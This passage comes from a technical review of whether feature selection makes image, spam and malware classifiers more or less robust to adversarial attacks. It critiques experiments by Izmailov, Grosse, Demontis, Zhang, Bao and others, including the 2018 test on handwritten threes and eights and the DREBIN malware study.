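The half-gaps must be estimated from data, which makes features near the threshold hard to classify. Soft-thresholding handles this well because it gives a feature just above the threshold a weight close to zero. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, estimate the averages and variances from n examples and insert them into the optimal rule. They prove that the attacked error exceeds the lowest possible one by an amount that shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features. In a simulation, they gave 49 of 50 features a half-gap exactly equal to ε. Their method's excess error kept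 falling as the training set grew. A classifier that used the estimated class averages as weights levelled off at a higher error, because it kept using the 49 features the attacker could erase.

### Other attacks and correlated features

For an attacker limited by straight-line distance, the optimal rule no longer deletes anything. Dan and colleagues' theorem covers this case too, and for independent features it gives weights proportional to

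m/(s² + c)

where c grows with the budget. Weight penalties and adversarial training shrink weights in the same way, and the result is zero only if m is zero. A straight-line budget of 0.1 cuts B's weight from 125 to 2.1, so B remains in the classifier but has almost no influence. If all features have the same spread and the classes are equally common, the best clean classifier is also the best under attack, as Dobriban and colleagues show. Dan and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover sparse attacks.

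When features are correlated, comparing each half-gap with ε can give the wrong answer even for a dense attack. In Dan and colleagues' general solution, the attacker chooses the shift z, within the budget, that brings the class averages closest together relative to the data's variation. With μ for the list of half-gaps and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, the best weights are

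w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z)

When features are correlated, the best weight for each depends on the others. Suppose two features each have spread 1 and their correlation within each class is 0.9. The first has a half-gap of 1, and the second has the same average in both classes. The second could be the brightness of a background pixel, which a classifier can subtract to correct for lighting. By itself it has no mutual information with the class, and its half-gap of zero is below any attacker's budget. But with a budget of ε = 0.1, the best weights are 4.3 and −3.7, and the error under attack is 3.1%, compared with 18% if the background pixel is removed.

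The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the second feature has a half-gap of 0.5, five times the budget. Its best weight is zero, with or without the attack, because the first feature already contains all of its information about the class.

### Redundancy and joint effects

Scoring features one at a time misses information that exists only in combinations. If the class depends on whether two yes-or-no features agree, each feature alone can carry zero bits of information about the class, even though the pair carries 1 bit, so a filter that scores them separately would delete both.

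Scoring features separately also fails to identify duplicates. Ten copies of B would each score 0.98 bits and rank above A. Deleting redundant features is a common response, but whether it is safe depends on the attack. A dense attacker can move every copy by ε, so extra copies offer no protection. An attacker with a straight-line budget has to divide it among the copies. With 16 copies of B and a budget of 0.1, each copy moves by only 0.025, and a classifier that averages them has an attacked error of 11%, compared with 99.4% for a single copy.

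Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020), in *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, derived a general version of this result. Their attacker tries to minimise the mutual information between the altered input and the quantity of interest, subject to a limit D on the perturbation's average squared length. If the input consists of n exact copies of a normally distributed quantity with variance 1, and D is at most n, the information left after the best attack is

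½ · log₂(n/D)

With D = 0.5, this is 0.5 bits for one copy and 2.5 bits for 16 copies. Yi and colleagues see the result as support for their hypothesis that deep networks are fragile because they compress their inputs into as few features as accurate classification requires. If they are right, deleting redundant features could make a classifier easier to attack.

Scoring all the features jointly would account for redundancy and combinations, but not for the attacker's budget. Dan and colleagues compare two datasets, each with d independent features of spread 1. In the first, every feature has a half-gap of 6/√d. In the second, one feature has a half-gap of 6 and the rest have half-gaps of zero. In both datasets, the features jointly have the same mutual information with the class, and the best clean error is about one in a billion. But against a dense attack with ε = 6/√d, no classifier can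 beat guessing on the first dataset, while the best error on the second remains tiny when d is large.

### Measures that include the attacker

Mutual information can be measured on attacked inputs instead, but the result depends on the attack. An attack that shifts B by 0.1 swaps the two class averages, so B still carries 0.98 bits of information about the class even though the classifier is wrong 99.4% of the time. The attack that removes the most information shifts B by 0.05, which gives B the same distribution in both classes and leaves zero bits. A useful measure must therefore search for the attack that leaves the least information, as Yi and colleagues' definition does.

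Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, proposed a measure of this kind that needs no class labels. They consider a representation g, which is any function that turns an input into one or more features. Its worst-case mutual information is the smallest value of I(X′; g(X′)) over all distributions X′ that an attacker can produce by moving each input by at most ε. Its vulnerability is the amount lost:

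vulnerability = I(X; g(X)) − worst-case mutual information

Suppose the representation is just the sign of one feature. On clean data, half the signs are positive, so the sign has 1 bit of information about the input. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can make B negative for all but 0.3% of inputs, so its sign is almost constant and has only 0.03 bits left. For A, the attacker can reduce the share of positive signs only from 50% to 48.9%, and the sign loses less than a thousandth of a bit. The measure therefore ranks A above B, as a test for removal should.

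For signs of linear scores in the two-class model, vulnerability is closely tied to the error that an attack adds. If the attacker can reduce the share of positive signs from ½ to ½ − q, then q is between half and all of the increase in error under attack. The vulnerability is 1 − H(½ − q), where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p.

Because the measure doesn't use labels, a feature can score well without being of any use. The overall brightness of an image may be hard for an attacker to change much and still reveal nothing about the digit. High worst-case mutual information is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, as Zhu and colleagues' main theorem makes explicit. With K equally common classes, every classifier built on the representation satisfies

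attacked error ≥ 1 − (worst-case mutual information in bits + 1) / log₂K

On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network tested had 1.56 bits at its output layer, which implies an error under attack of at least 23%. The robust networks' actual error under attack was around 50%. With only two classes, as in malware detection, the theorem's lower bound on error is never above zero, so it is uninformative.

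Zhu and colleagues then trained representations on CIFAR-10 images without labels, and afterwards trained a small classifier on top with labels. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels:

| Representation maximises | Training of the classifier on top | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mutual information | Ordinary | 41.2% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary mutual information | Adversarial | 70.3% | 84.9% |
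| Worst-case mutual information | Ordinary | 37.5% | 85.9% |
| Worst-case mutual information | Adversarial | 47.7% | 68.5% |

Adversarially training only the top classifier could not make up for a vulnerable representation. Adversarially training the whole network with labels did better than any of these combinations, with an error of 29.3% on clean inputs and 59.5% on attacked inputs.

The measure can also score individual neurons. Zhu and colleagues found that neurons in the second layer of a small network were less vulnerable after adversarial training than after ordinary training. They did not test whether deleting the vulnerable neurons helps. Estimating the measure is much harder than computing a variance, since it requires a neural network to estimate the mutual information and a search for the worst perturbation.

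*Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) uses mutual information to strengthen the attacks in adversarial training. It penalises the information shared between a network's features for the attacked image and those for the original, which pushes the attack to disturb all the non-robust features. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) also uses mutual information, deriving a trade-off for models that turn images and instructions into actions. It uses the mutual information between actions instead of accuracy.

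*Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) estimates how much information a detector's features contain about the label, which is whether an image is real or generated, with and without an attack, throughout adversarial training. The estimate is the entropy of the labels minus the detector's average logarithmic loss. It drops when the detector is confidently wrong and can become negative, even if the true mutual information stays high, as it does when an attack swaps the class averages of B.

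## The experiment on handwritten threes and eights

The claim that low-variance features enable attacks comes from a six-page paper that Izmailov and colleagues presented at a US military communications conference in October 2018. They wanted to learn which properties of data an attacker can exploit, and used MNIST as a simple test case before moving on to security data. Both the attack and the defence they tried are much simpler than today's.

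### Design

Izmailov and colleagues kept only the threes and eights because the two digits look alike. They standardised all 784 pixels and trained a linear SVM, an SVM with a radial kernel and a neural network. The linear SVM misclassified about 3% of the unaltered test images, and the other two about 1% each.

The attack is a random search. The attacker picks a pixel at random, makes it slightly brighter or darker, and recomputes the classifier's score. The attacker keeps the change if the score moves towards the other class. The search succeeds when the score changes sign, and fails if the attacker runs out of permitted changes first. Izmailov and colleagues raised the limit on each pixel's change, which they call the magnitude of the attack, in steps from 0 to 50%.

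The researchers built a set of adversarial images against each classifier and tested all three classifiers on every set, which gives nine error rates at each magnitude. Three of these measure white-box attacks. The other six measure transfer, meaning how often images built to fool one classifier also fool another.

After each round of pixel deletion, the researchers reran the attacks on the reduced images, as an adaptive attacker would, which is a strength of the design.

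### Attacks on all 784 pixels

With all pixels included, the error rose with the magnitude in almost all of the nine combinations. The linear SVM was the easiest to fool, taking a median of 903 attempts, compared with 1,699 for the radial SVM and 1,911 for the network. About half of all random changes push a linear score toward the wrong class, so the search kept roughly 450 of the 903 small changes it tried, fewer than one per pixel.

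Images that fooled the linear SVM had little effect on the other two classifiers, which seems to contradict the common finding that adversarial examples transfer. Izmailov and colleagues explain that the linear SVM is fooled by so little noise that the same images barely disturb the others. Their stopping rule adds to this effect. The search ends as soon as the score changes sign, so each image lies just across the boundary of the classifier it targets and may contain much less noise than the budget allows. An attacker who wanted the images to transfer would continue the search past that point.

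### Deleting pixels

Izmailov and colleagues first deleted the pixels that varied little, leaving 298 of the 784. The nine error curves looked much the same, and the team concluded that this step "helps very little" against attacks.

Most pixels in MNIST are either inked or blank, so a pixel can have a low variance only if it is nearly always the same, and then it reveals almost nothing about the digit. The corner pixel with ink in one image out of 10,000 can have at most 0.0015 bits of mutual information with the class. The deleted pixels therefore resemble the 500 uninformative features in the earlier example, not feature B, which varied little but predicted the class well. The experiment did not test what happens when features like B are deleted.

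Next, Izmailov and colleagues ranked the 298 pixels by mutual information and kept only 17, about 2% of the original image. This time the error under attack fell substantially. The linear SVM was still slightly worse than the other two classifiers on clean images, but its error now rose more slowly than theirs as the attack magnitude increased.

This improvement almost certainly came from the mutual information ranking alone. Pixels that hardly vary have hardly any mutual information with the label, so ranking all 784 pixels at the start would probably have selected the same 17. The improvement is consistent with the MNIST experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, who selected pixels by their correlation with the label.

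Izmailov and colleagues attribute the linear SVM's improvement to the smaller number of pixels, which leaves fewer small changes to add up. They also say that nonlinear classifiers become more fragile on fewer pixels, but don't explain why. One possible reason is that a nonlinear classifier can draw a second boundary around a narrow class.

### Errors that remained with 17 pixels

The improvement still left the classifiers badly exposed. For the 17-pixel images, Izmailov and colleagues give these error rates:

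| Digit | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4% | 93% |
| 8 | 6.0% | 55% |

They don't name the classifier, though a diagram accompanying the explanation refers to nonlinear ones. The error rates under attack appear to be for the largest magnitude, 50%. If the two digits are equally common, the attack raises the average error from 4.7% to 74%, which is worse than chance. Even without an attack, the error is higher than the 1% to 3% the classifiers had when they used all the pixels.

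To explain the difference between the digits, Izmailov and colleagues plotted the 17-pixel images along their first two principal components, before and after the attack. The threes had moved much further from their original distribution than the eights. The researchers attributed this to the unequal variability of the two digits.

The error rates fit this explanation. In the earlier one-feature example, the narrow class also had the lower clean error and the higher attacked error. But Izmailov and colleagues didn't report the variances of the two digits on the 17 pixels or check whether the difference disappears when the variances are equal. A shift in distribution is also a common effect of attacks, so the shift alone doesn't show that unequal variance is the cause. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) measured the distance between the distributions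 of genuine and adversarial inputs and found marked differences on MNIST, with similar results on malware.

### Two descriptions of the budget

Izmailov and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of the magnitude. In one passage, a magnitude of 50% lets a pixel change by up to half of "the individual pixel variation" in the test set. In another, which includes a formula, it lets a pixel change by up to half of its current value. Both descriptions are also ambiguous, because "variation" could mean the standard deviation or the full range, and the current value could be in units of brightness or in standardised units.

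The choice matters most for pixels that hardly vary. Suppose a pixel is blank in the image under attack. The table shows how much the attacker could change its brightness at a magnitude of 50%:

| Meaning of 50% | Corner pixel, spread 0.01 | Pixel with ink in half the images, spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the standard deviation | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Half the full range | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half the current brightness | 0 | 0 |
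| Half the current standardised value | 0.00005 | 0.25 |

The attacker has an advantage on low-variance pixels only if the budget is based on the full range, which lets the corner pixel move by 50 standard deviations. If the budget is half the standard deviation, deleting the low-variance pixels should make little difference, as Izmailov and colleagues found. If the budget depends on the current value, the attacker can barely change these pixels.

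Two results suggest that the budget did not depend on a pixel's current value. The attacks made large average changes near the edges of the image, where most pixels are blank. They also flipped 93% of the threes, and the most direct way to make a three look like an eight is to add ink where the three has none. A budget based on the current value would have made both results very difficult to achieve.

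That leaves the standard deviation and the full range. If the full range is meant, the 93% would not be very alarming, because an attacker who can change every pixel by half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, which no classifier can label better than by guessing. Results at smaller magnitudes would be more informative about the defence, but Izmailov and colleagues present them only as curves.

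### The strength of the attack

The random search modifies the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. FGSM computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. Izmailov and colleagues dropped the gradient so that their adversarial images would be less specific to one classifier.

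This does not weaken the search against a linear SVM. Each pixel contributes to the score separately, so an attacker who keeps every helpful change and continues until the budget runs out reaches the worst possible perturbation.

With a neural network or a radial SVM, by contrast, a change to one pixel may help the attacker only in combination with a change to another. The search tries one pixel at a time, so it would reject both changes. Gradient attacks can change all the pixels together. Stronger versions, such as projected gradient descent, which Xiong and colleagues list among the common methods, take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. The errors that Izmailov and colleagues measured for their two nonlinear classifiers are therefore lower bounds.

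A stronger attack could only raise the errors of the other two classifiers, so the linear SVM on 17 pixels would keep its advantage. It is less certain that deleting pixels helps the nonlinear classifiers. Their error under attack could have dropped partly because the attack's search fails more often on 17 pixels than on 784.

### Missing comparisons

Izmailov and colleagues did not compare their selected pixels with a random selection of the same size. Under a strong attack, deleting features can lower the attacked error even if the deletion is completely arbitrary. Suppose that 784 independent features all have a half-gap of 0.1 and a spread of 1, and that the attacker's budget is 0.2. This attack reverses every feature:

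| Features kept | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Any 17 | 34% | 66% |

The attacked error falls by a third even though the 17 features are no better than the rest. With fewer features, the classifier makes more errors on clean inputs but fewer under attack. In the MNIST experiment, the clean error stayed near 5%, so the 17 pixels were clearly much more informative than an average set. But without a control using randomly chosen pixels, we can't tell how much of the drop in attacked error came from choosing good pixels and how much from using so few.

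Izmailov and colleagues cite several defences that retrain a classifier in anticipation of attacks, but they tested none of them. Their results therefore don't show whether deleting 767 pixels protects a classifier better than adversarial training, which keeps every pixel and trains on attacked images.

The experiment would be hard to repeat exactly because Izmailov and colleagues do not give the thresholds for deleting pixels or the size of the neural network. They also do not indicate how much the results vary between training runs, and they used only one pair of digits. They expect the lessons to carry over to other images and to security data because adversarial examples are such a general phenomenon, but this is a conjecture.

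### From observations to a recommendation

Izmailov and colleagues deliberately don't propose specific mitigations, because they believe researchers should first understand what enables attacks. But they call two approaches promising. One is to select or construct features that an attack of the expected size hardly affects. The other is a "proactive geometric expansion" of the training data, which would make the attack smaller relative to the spread of the data. They don't explain how to do this.

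Unlike a variance filter, their advice on features takes account of the size of the attack.

Xiong and colleagues turned these observations into their firmer recommendation to remove low-variance features. They also credit the 2018 paper with suggesting the use of domain knowledge, which Izmailov and colleagues never mention. The misreading about variance is understandable, since Izmailov and colleagues call removing low-variability pixels the "obvious solution" just before they report that it didn't work, and they promise practical guidance in their abstract.

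### Later work by the same researchers

No replication of the experiment appears to have been published, and its authors soon moved on to other defences. Two months after the conference, Lindqvist, Sugrim and Izmailov (2018), in *AutoGAN*, attributed adversarial examples to gaps in the training data, which shift a classifier's boundary. Their defence uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network redraws the input image and the other classifies the result. On MNIST images altered by FGSM, the defence classified 89% correctly, compared with 1% for a network without it. But they assumed that attackers could access only the classifying network, so this did not test the defence against an attacker with full knowledge.

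Lindqvist and Izmailov (2020), in *Minimax Defense against Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, developed the idea further and tested it against stronger attacks. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, they report accuracies of 98.1% on MNIST and 73.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.9% and 83.1% on clean images. The defence relies on misleading attackers who follow the gradient. As Lindqvist and Izmailov acknowledge, attackers had already defeated earlier defences that hid the gradient, either by approximating it or by using another model's gradient.

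The 2018 paper had announced security data as the next step, and the work that followed used another defence. Izmailov, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Boosting of Classifiers for Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, combined the decisions of many different classifiers. They report that accuracy under attack rose from 0% to between 90% and 95% for network intrusion detection, and from 0% to about 85% for colour images, where clean accuracy stayed at 90%. McDaniel also turned to intrusion detection, co-authoring *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* with Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues.

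Deleting features has remained a minor approach in the wider field too. *HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) describes existing defences as mainly adversarial training and changes to model architecture.

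## Automatic feature selection on malware data

Keeping only the 17 pixels with the most mutual information made a digit classifier harder to fool, but that attacker could change every remaining pixel a little. Many malware features, by contrast, are yes or no, and each change takes the malware's author some work and may break the program. The natural attack is therefore sparse, meaning it changes only a few features, and a classifier with fewer features can be easier to fool with such an attack.

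### Counting flips

Suppose a detector uses 100 yes/no features. Each adds 1 to the score if it points to malware and subtracts 1 if it points to a harmless app. An app that looks malicious on every feature scores 100. Each flip lowers the score by 2, so the attacker must flip 50 features to bring it to 0. With 20 features, the score starts at 20 and 10 flips are enough.

The proportion is the same for less clear-cut apps. If each feature independently points to the right class in 80% of apps, the average malicious app takes 30 flips with 100 features and 6 with 20. The error on clean data rises from practically zero to only 0.16%, so a designer who looked only at clean data would hardly notice the loss of robustness.

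A dense attacker can change every added feature too, but a sparse attacker can change only so many features, however many the classifier uses.

The best features to keep can therefore depend entirely on the attack. Take the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and 10,000 weak ones. Suppose a dense attacker may move every feature by 0.06, and a sparse attacker may move ten features by 2 each:

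| Features kept | Clean error | Error under dense attack | Error under sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| The 10,000 weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.3% |

Ranking features individually by mutual information keeps the strong feature. This helps against the dense attack, but the sparse attacker needs to change only that feature.

### Which weights suit which attack

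Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, give the theory behind this reversal. An attacker with full knowledge can lower a linear score by the budget multiplied by some measure of the weights, and the measure depends on how the budget limits the attacker:

| Limit on the attacker | What multiplies the budget | Effect of penalising it in training |
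|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any feature | Sum of the absolute weights | Many weights become exactly zero |
| Straight-line distance | Length of the weight vector | Weights shrink, but few reach zero |
| Sum of all changes | Largest absolute weight | Weights become more even |

For yes/no features, the sum of all changes is the number of flips.

Demontis and colleagues build on a 2009 theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor about SVMs. An SVM minimises the hinge loss, which is zero for training examples well on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily for the others. Suppose an attacker may perturb the training examples by a total of c, and training must find the weights with the lowest loss after the worst such perturbation. If no linear classifier separates the training examples perfectly, the solution is the same as for ordinary training with an added penalty. Training then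 minimises

c · (size of the weights) + (sum of the hinge losses)

where the table's middle column gives the right way to measure the size.

The lasso selects features automatically because it penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes some weights to zero and so removes those features from the classifier. According to the theorem, the lasso is a good defence against dense attacks, but for sparse attacks it is better to spread the weight over many features so that no single change has much effect.

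*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) supports the half of this argument about dense weights, though its method makes the input sparse before classification rather than the weights. If a signal needs only K of its N dimensions, this method reduces an attack's effect on a linear classifier to roughly K/N of its original size, with high probability. For an image of a digit that needs 78 of 784 dimensions, the effect falls to about a tenth.

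Demontis and colleagues tested sparse attacks on detectors for spam and malicious PDF files. The spam detector used the presence or absence of 200 words. The PDF detector used counts of 114 keywords that describe objects inside the file. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might break the file. They trained each SVM on 500 examples. On both tasks, the SVM that penalised its largest weight lost detection performance most slowly as the attacker made more changes.

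Even weights have a practical drawback, because the detector must store and compute every feature. Demontis and colleagues wanted classifiers that also run on phones, so they proposed a compromise called the octagonal penalty:

(1 − ρ) · (sum of the absolute weights) + ρ · (largest absolute weight)

Raising ρ towards 1 makes the weights more even, and lowering it sets more of them to zero. In the tests, this SVM used far fewer features and was still reasonably robust.

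Demontis and colleagues never tested the maximum-norm attack, against which the lasso should in theory work best. The attack they call dense instead limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs. They tried it only on digits and illustrate it with a single nine. They also chose each SVM's settings based partly on how even its weights were and partly on how many were zero, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

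### Android apps and 20 added entries

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) tested feature deletion in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. They used DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious Android apps with 545,333 yes/no features. More than half of the features are network addresses, most of which occur in only one app. The average app has 48 of the features.

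The attacker knew the network and could add up to 20 entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and the permissions it requests. The attacker could not remove anything or change the code, so the app kept working. Grosse and colleagues measured attack success as the share of malicious apps that the network detected before the additions but missed after them.

Their main network had two layers of 200 neurons and about 98% accuracy on clean apps. It missed about 7% of the malware. The attack succeeded on about 62% of the rest, which brings the total missed to about 65%. Grosse and colleagues then trained new networks on fewer features and ran the attack afresh on each:

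| Features the network could use | Attack success |
|---|---|
| All 545,333 | about 62% |
| Manifest entries only (233,727) | up to 99% |
| The n with the most mutual information, n up to 1,600 | at least 70% |
| The 1,700 with the most mutual information | about 60% |
| Those with the least mutual information | 82% on average |

The 99% is weak evidence about the effect of the number of features. Restricting the network to the manifest leaves it with all the features that the attacker can change and no others, so a poor result was to be expected.

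Grosse and colleagues also tested a filter that removed features found in very few apps, using four thresholds that left between 177,438 and 44,942 features. A yes/no feature found in four of 129,013 apps has a standard deviation of about 0.006, so this is effectively a variance filter. It mostly made the attack easier. The mildest threshold lowered attack success by around 8% in one setting, but the improvement did not recur consistently, and they treat it as an exception.

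It is unclear how much selecting features by mutual information changed the attack's success rate. With fewer than 250 features, the networks classified too poorly to be worth attacking. Between 250 and 1,600 features, the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time, more often than against the full network, and needed about 12.5 additions on average instead of 15. But Grosse and colleagues trained these networks on batches that were half malware, and elsewhere they report 69% attack success for the full network trained that way, so the increase could be close to zero. Success rates against full networks of the same design ranged from 63% to 78% depending on the share of malware in training. The reduced networks also varied strongly, so the dip to 60% at 1,700 features may be chance.

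Grosse and colleagues attribute the harm to each feature having more influence when there are fewer of them, as in the flip-counting example, but that can't be the whole explanation. When they reversed the ranking and kept the least informative features, the sets were much larger because a great many features tied for last place. Yet attack success was higher, between 70% and 88%, and above 90% for the smallest of these sets.

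Rare features may be another reason. Suppose a manifest entry occurs in one of every 1,000 harmless apps and one of every 100,000 malicious ones. Its mutual information with the class is only about 0.0005 bits when the classes are equally common, because it is almost always absent. When it is present, however, it multiplies the odds that the app is harmless by 100, so the best classifier on clean data gives it a large weight. An attacker can add the entry to any app, however rare it is in ordinary ones. It is the yes/no counterpart of a low-variance feature with a large weight. The frequency filter wouldn't have removed it, since an entry in one of every 1,000 harmless apps occurs in more than 100 apps in DREBIN.

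Grosse and colleagues didn't examine which entries the attack added, so this explanation remains untested. They could not recommend feature reduction as a defence, but left open the possibility that a more refined selection could work.

Two other defences in the same study did somewhat better. Distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities instead of the true labels, lowered attack success to about 40% but made the network miss more unaltered malware. Retraining was also unreliable. In one case, retraining a network on 100 attacked apps lowered attack success from 73% to 67%, but using 250 raised it to 79%.

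### Two measures of security

Earlier studies had reported that feature selection can make a spam filter easier to evade. Starting from this finding, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, first published in 2016, whether a better selection could avoid the harm. They measure security by the hardness of evasion, which is the smallest change that gets a malicious input past the classifier, averaged over all malicious inputs. For yes/no features, the size of the change is the number of features flipped.

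Their method chooses the set of features that maximises

accuracy + λ · (hardness of evasion)

where λ sets how much security counts. Starting from no features, it tries adding each one in turn, trains a classifier, attacks it, and keeps the feature that gives the highest total. It can also start from all the features and remove them one by one. Either way it needs a great deal of computing. To pick 100 features out of 500, it must train and attack classifiers on 45,050 different sets.

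For spam, Zhang and colleagues used 500 words and a linear SVM, and let the attacker change up to 20 words in an email. Their method and ordinary selection based only on accuracy did about equally well on unaltered emails. Under attack, their method always detected significantly more spam at the same rate of false alarms. But an attacker who could change 20 words got past the filter almost every time, even when working from a substitute model.

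On PDF files, represented by 114 keyword counts and classified by an SVM with a radial kernel, their method did better on average, but its results varied more. Few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker had full knowledge. Part of the gain came from choosing keywords that are more common in malicious files, which the attacker could not remove.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether evenly distributed weights are a reliable sign of security. They trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between how even the weights were and how hard the classifier was to evade. This is consistent with the theorem that Demontis and colleagues use, because the theorem balances the largest weight against the errors on the data, and evenness doesn't account for those errors. If 100 equally weighted features each point to the right class 80% of the time, evading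 the classifier takes 30 flips on average. If they are right only 55% of the time, it takes 5, although the weights are just as even.

In *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu aim to disprove the idea that feature selection weakens a classifier. They argue that changing ten features distorts a 20-feature input much more than a 100-feature input. They therefore divide the smallest change that fools the classifier by the largest change possible. For f features that range from 0 to 1, they divide the sum of changes by f and the straight-line distance by √f. The largest change to any single feature needs no correction.

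They trained linear classifiers with the lasso on three tasks: handwritten sevens against nines, ransomware against harmless programs, and malicious against harmless PDF files. By the relative measure, fewer features made all three kinds of attack harder on all three tasks. For the digits, they also report the change in absolute terms, and the two measures disagree:

| Attacker minimises | Absolute change needed, 10 pixels instead of 784 | Relative change needed |
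|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | Falls to a third | Rises |
| Straight-line distance | Falls somewhat | Rises |
| Largest change to any pixel | Rises | Rises (same measure) |

All the figures show a gain, but its relative size is uncertain. The paper reports a fourfold rise in the sum of changes, but dividing its absolute figures by the number of pixels gives a rise of about 26 times. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning Systems through Dimensionality Reduction and Denoising* (Bao, 2018), a student project from the same year with much the same experiments, reports a rise of more than tenfold. For the largest change to any pixel, the paper reports a tenfold rise and the student project a rise of about 40%.

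The two sides have compatible findings but disagree about which measure should count as security. Both find that a sparse attacker usually needs fewer changes, in absolute terms, when the classifier has fewer features. The lasso results also follow the pattern that Demontis and colleagues' theory predicts, with more resistance to attacks that limit the change to each pixel and less to attacks that limit the sum of changes.

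For malware, the absolute count of changed features is the better measure. An attacker's work depends on how many features must change, whatever share of the total they are. In the flip-counting example, the attacker must change half the features whether there are 100 or 20, so the relative measure is the same for 50 flips as for 10. A detector can even look safer by the relative measure when evading it takes less work. The attack in Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu's paper also changes malware features as if they were freely adjustable numbers, with no rule to keep the program working.

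The paper's best argument for the relative measure is that a larger distortion should be easier to detect. The distance between the distributions of attacked and genuine inputs grew rapidly as the number of features fell. But the distance between two sets of genuine inputs grew at about the same rate, so the attacked inputs stood out no more clearly from ordinary variation. Some of the growth may come from the similarity measure itself. For two uniformly bright images, it equals 1 divided by the number of features, so cutting the features from 784 to 10 raises it from 1/784 to 1/10 even if nothing else changes. The paper also doesn't test a detector against an attacker who tries to avoid it.

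Bao also objects that Zhang and colleagues used only yes/no features, but the PDF features are counts. Another objection is that they cut the spam dictionary from more than 20,000 words to 500 before the comparison, although in earlier work on the same emails, robustness declined below 10,000 words. This criticism is fair, but it supports the other side of the dispute, because if the first cut had already made the filter easier to evade, the experiment understates the harm from ordinary selection.

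Using fewer features does not necessarily reduce security, even by the absolute measure. Bao reads Zhang and colleagues' curves as showing that security fell with the number of features under ordinary selection, but peaked at a fairly small number of features under Zhang and colleagues' method. Against an attacker with full knowledge, the classifier at that peak was only slightly more secure than the one using all 500 words. Bao concludes that the method is worth using when a designer has to reduce the number of features anyway, but is not enough as a main defence.

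A small experiment by Bao shows how deleting features can help. It used one feature that separates two classes and another that is pure noise. With ten training examples per class, an SVM that used both features drew a boundary that varied drastically over 20 repetitions, while an SVM that used only the informative feature stayed close to the best boundary. The first SVM gave the noise feature weight by chance, as also happens with the 500 uninformative features. Deleting such noise leaves the attacker fewer features to exploit, but a filter that keeps only the top few features also deletes informative ones that make the attack harder.

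### Five classifiers and four ways of reducing features

The studies so far used linear classifiers, SVMs or neural networks. Meymani and Razavi-Far trained an SVM and a neural network, but also a decision tree, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the most common class among the training examples closest to it. Their dataset is named after advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are long-running attacks by organised groups. It has more than 11,000 samples, more than 260 features and 16 classes.

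They compared four ways of reducing the features:

- Univariate mutual information keeps the features that individually reveal most about the class.
- Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values at a time and keeps the features whose shuffling hurts the classifier most.
- Recursive elimination repeatedly trains a model and drops the feature the model relies on least.
- Principal component analysis replaces the features with the leading principal components.

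Permutation importance and mutual information gave the most consistent improvements. For the SVM, all four methods reduced the loss of accuracy under every attack, and permutation importance clearly reduced it the most. For the random forest, however, mutual information increased the loss in four of the five attack settings. The neural network lost less accuracy with all four methods, so model size doesn't explain the difference. Principal component analysis, the closest of the four to deleting features by variance, gave inconsistent results. It helped the decision tree keep its accuracy against shifted inputs but made the nearest-neighbour classifier much worse.

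These attacks have little in common with the evasion attacks on Android apps. In three of the five settings, the attacker tampered with the training data, flipping 5% or 15% of the labels in two and planting a backdoor in the third. A backdoor is a small pattern that the classifier learns to associate with a chosen class. Selection by mutual information uses the same labels, so flipped labels can affect both which features it keeps and what the classifier learns from them.

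The other two settings altered only the test inputs, by adding the same number to every feature of every input. Meymani and Razavi-Far picked the number that did the most damage to the classifiers on average, up to a limit of 0.25 or 0.5. Like random noise, such a shift is much weaker than an attack that chooses a direction for each feature. If a linear classifier has 260 weights of equal size and random sign, the shift typically moves its score about a sixteenth as far as a tailored attack of the same size.

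Their measure of success, the mitigation score, also needs careful reading. It is

(clean accuracy − attacked accuracy before reduction) − (clean accuracy − attacked accuracy after reduction)

A positive score means that the attack lowers accuracy by less after the reduction, but the reduced classifier can still be less accurate under attack. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy from 95% to 60% with all the features, and from 70% to 50% with a few of them. The mitigation score is +15 percentage points, although the reduced classifier is less accurate both with and without the attack.

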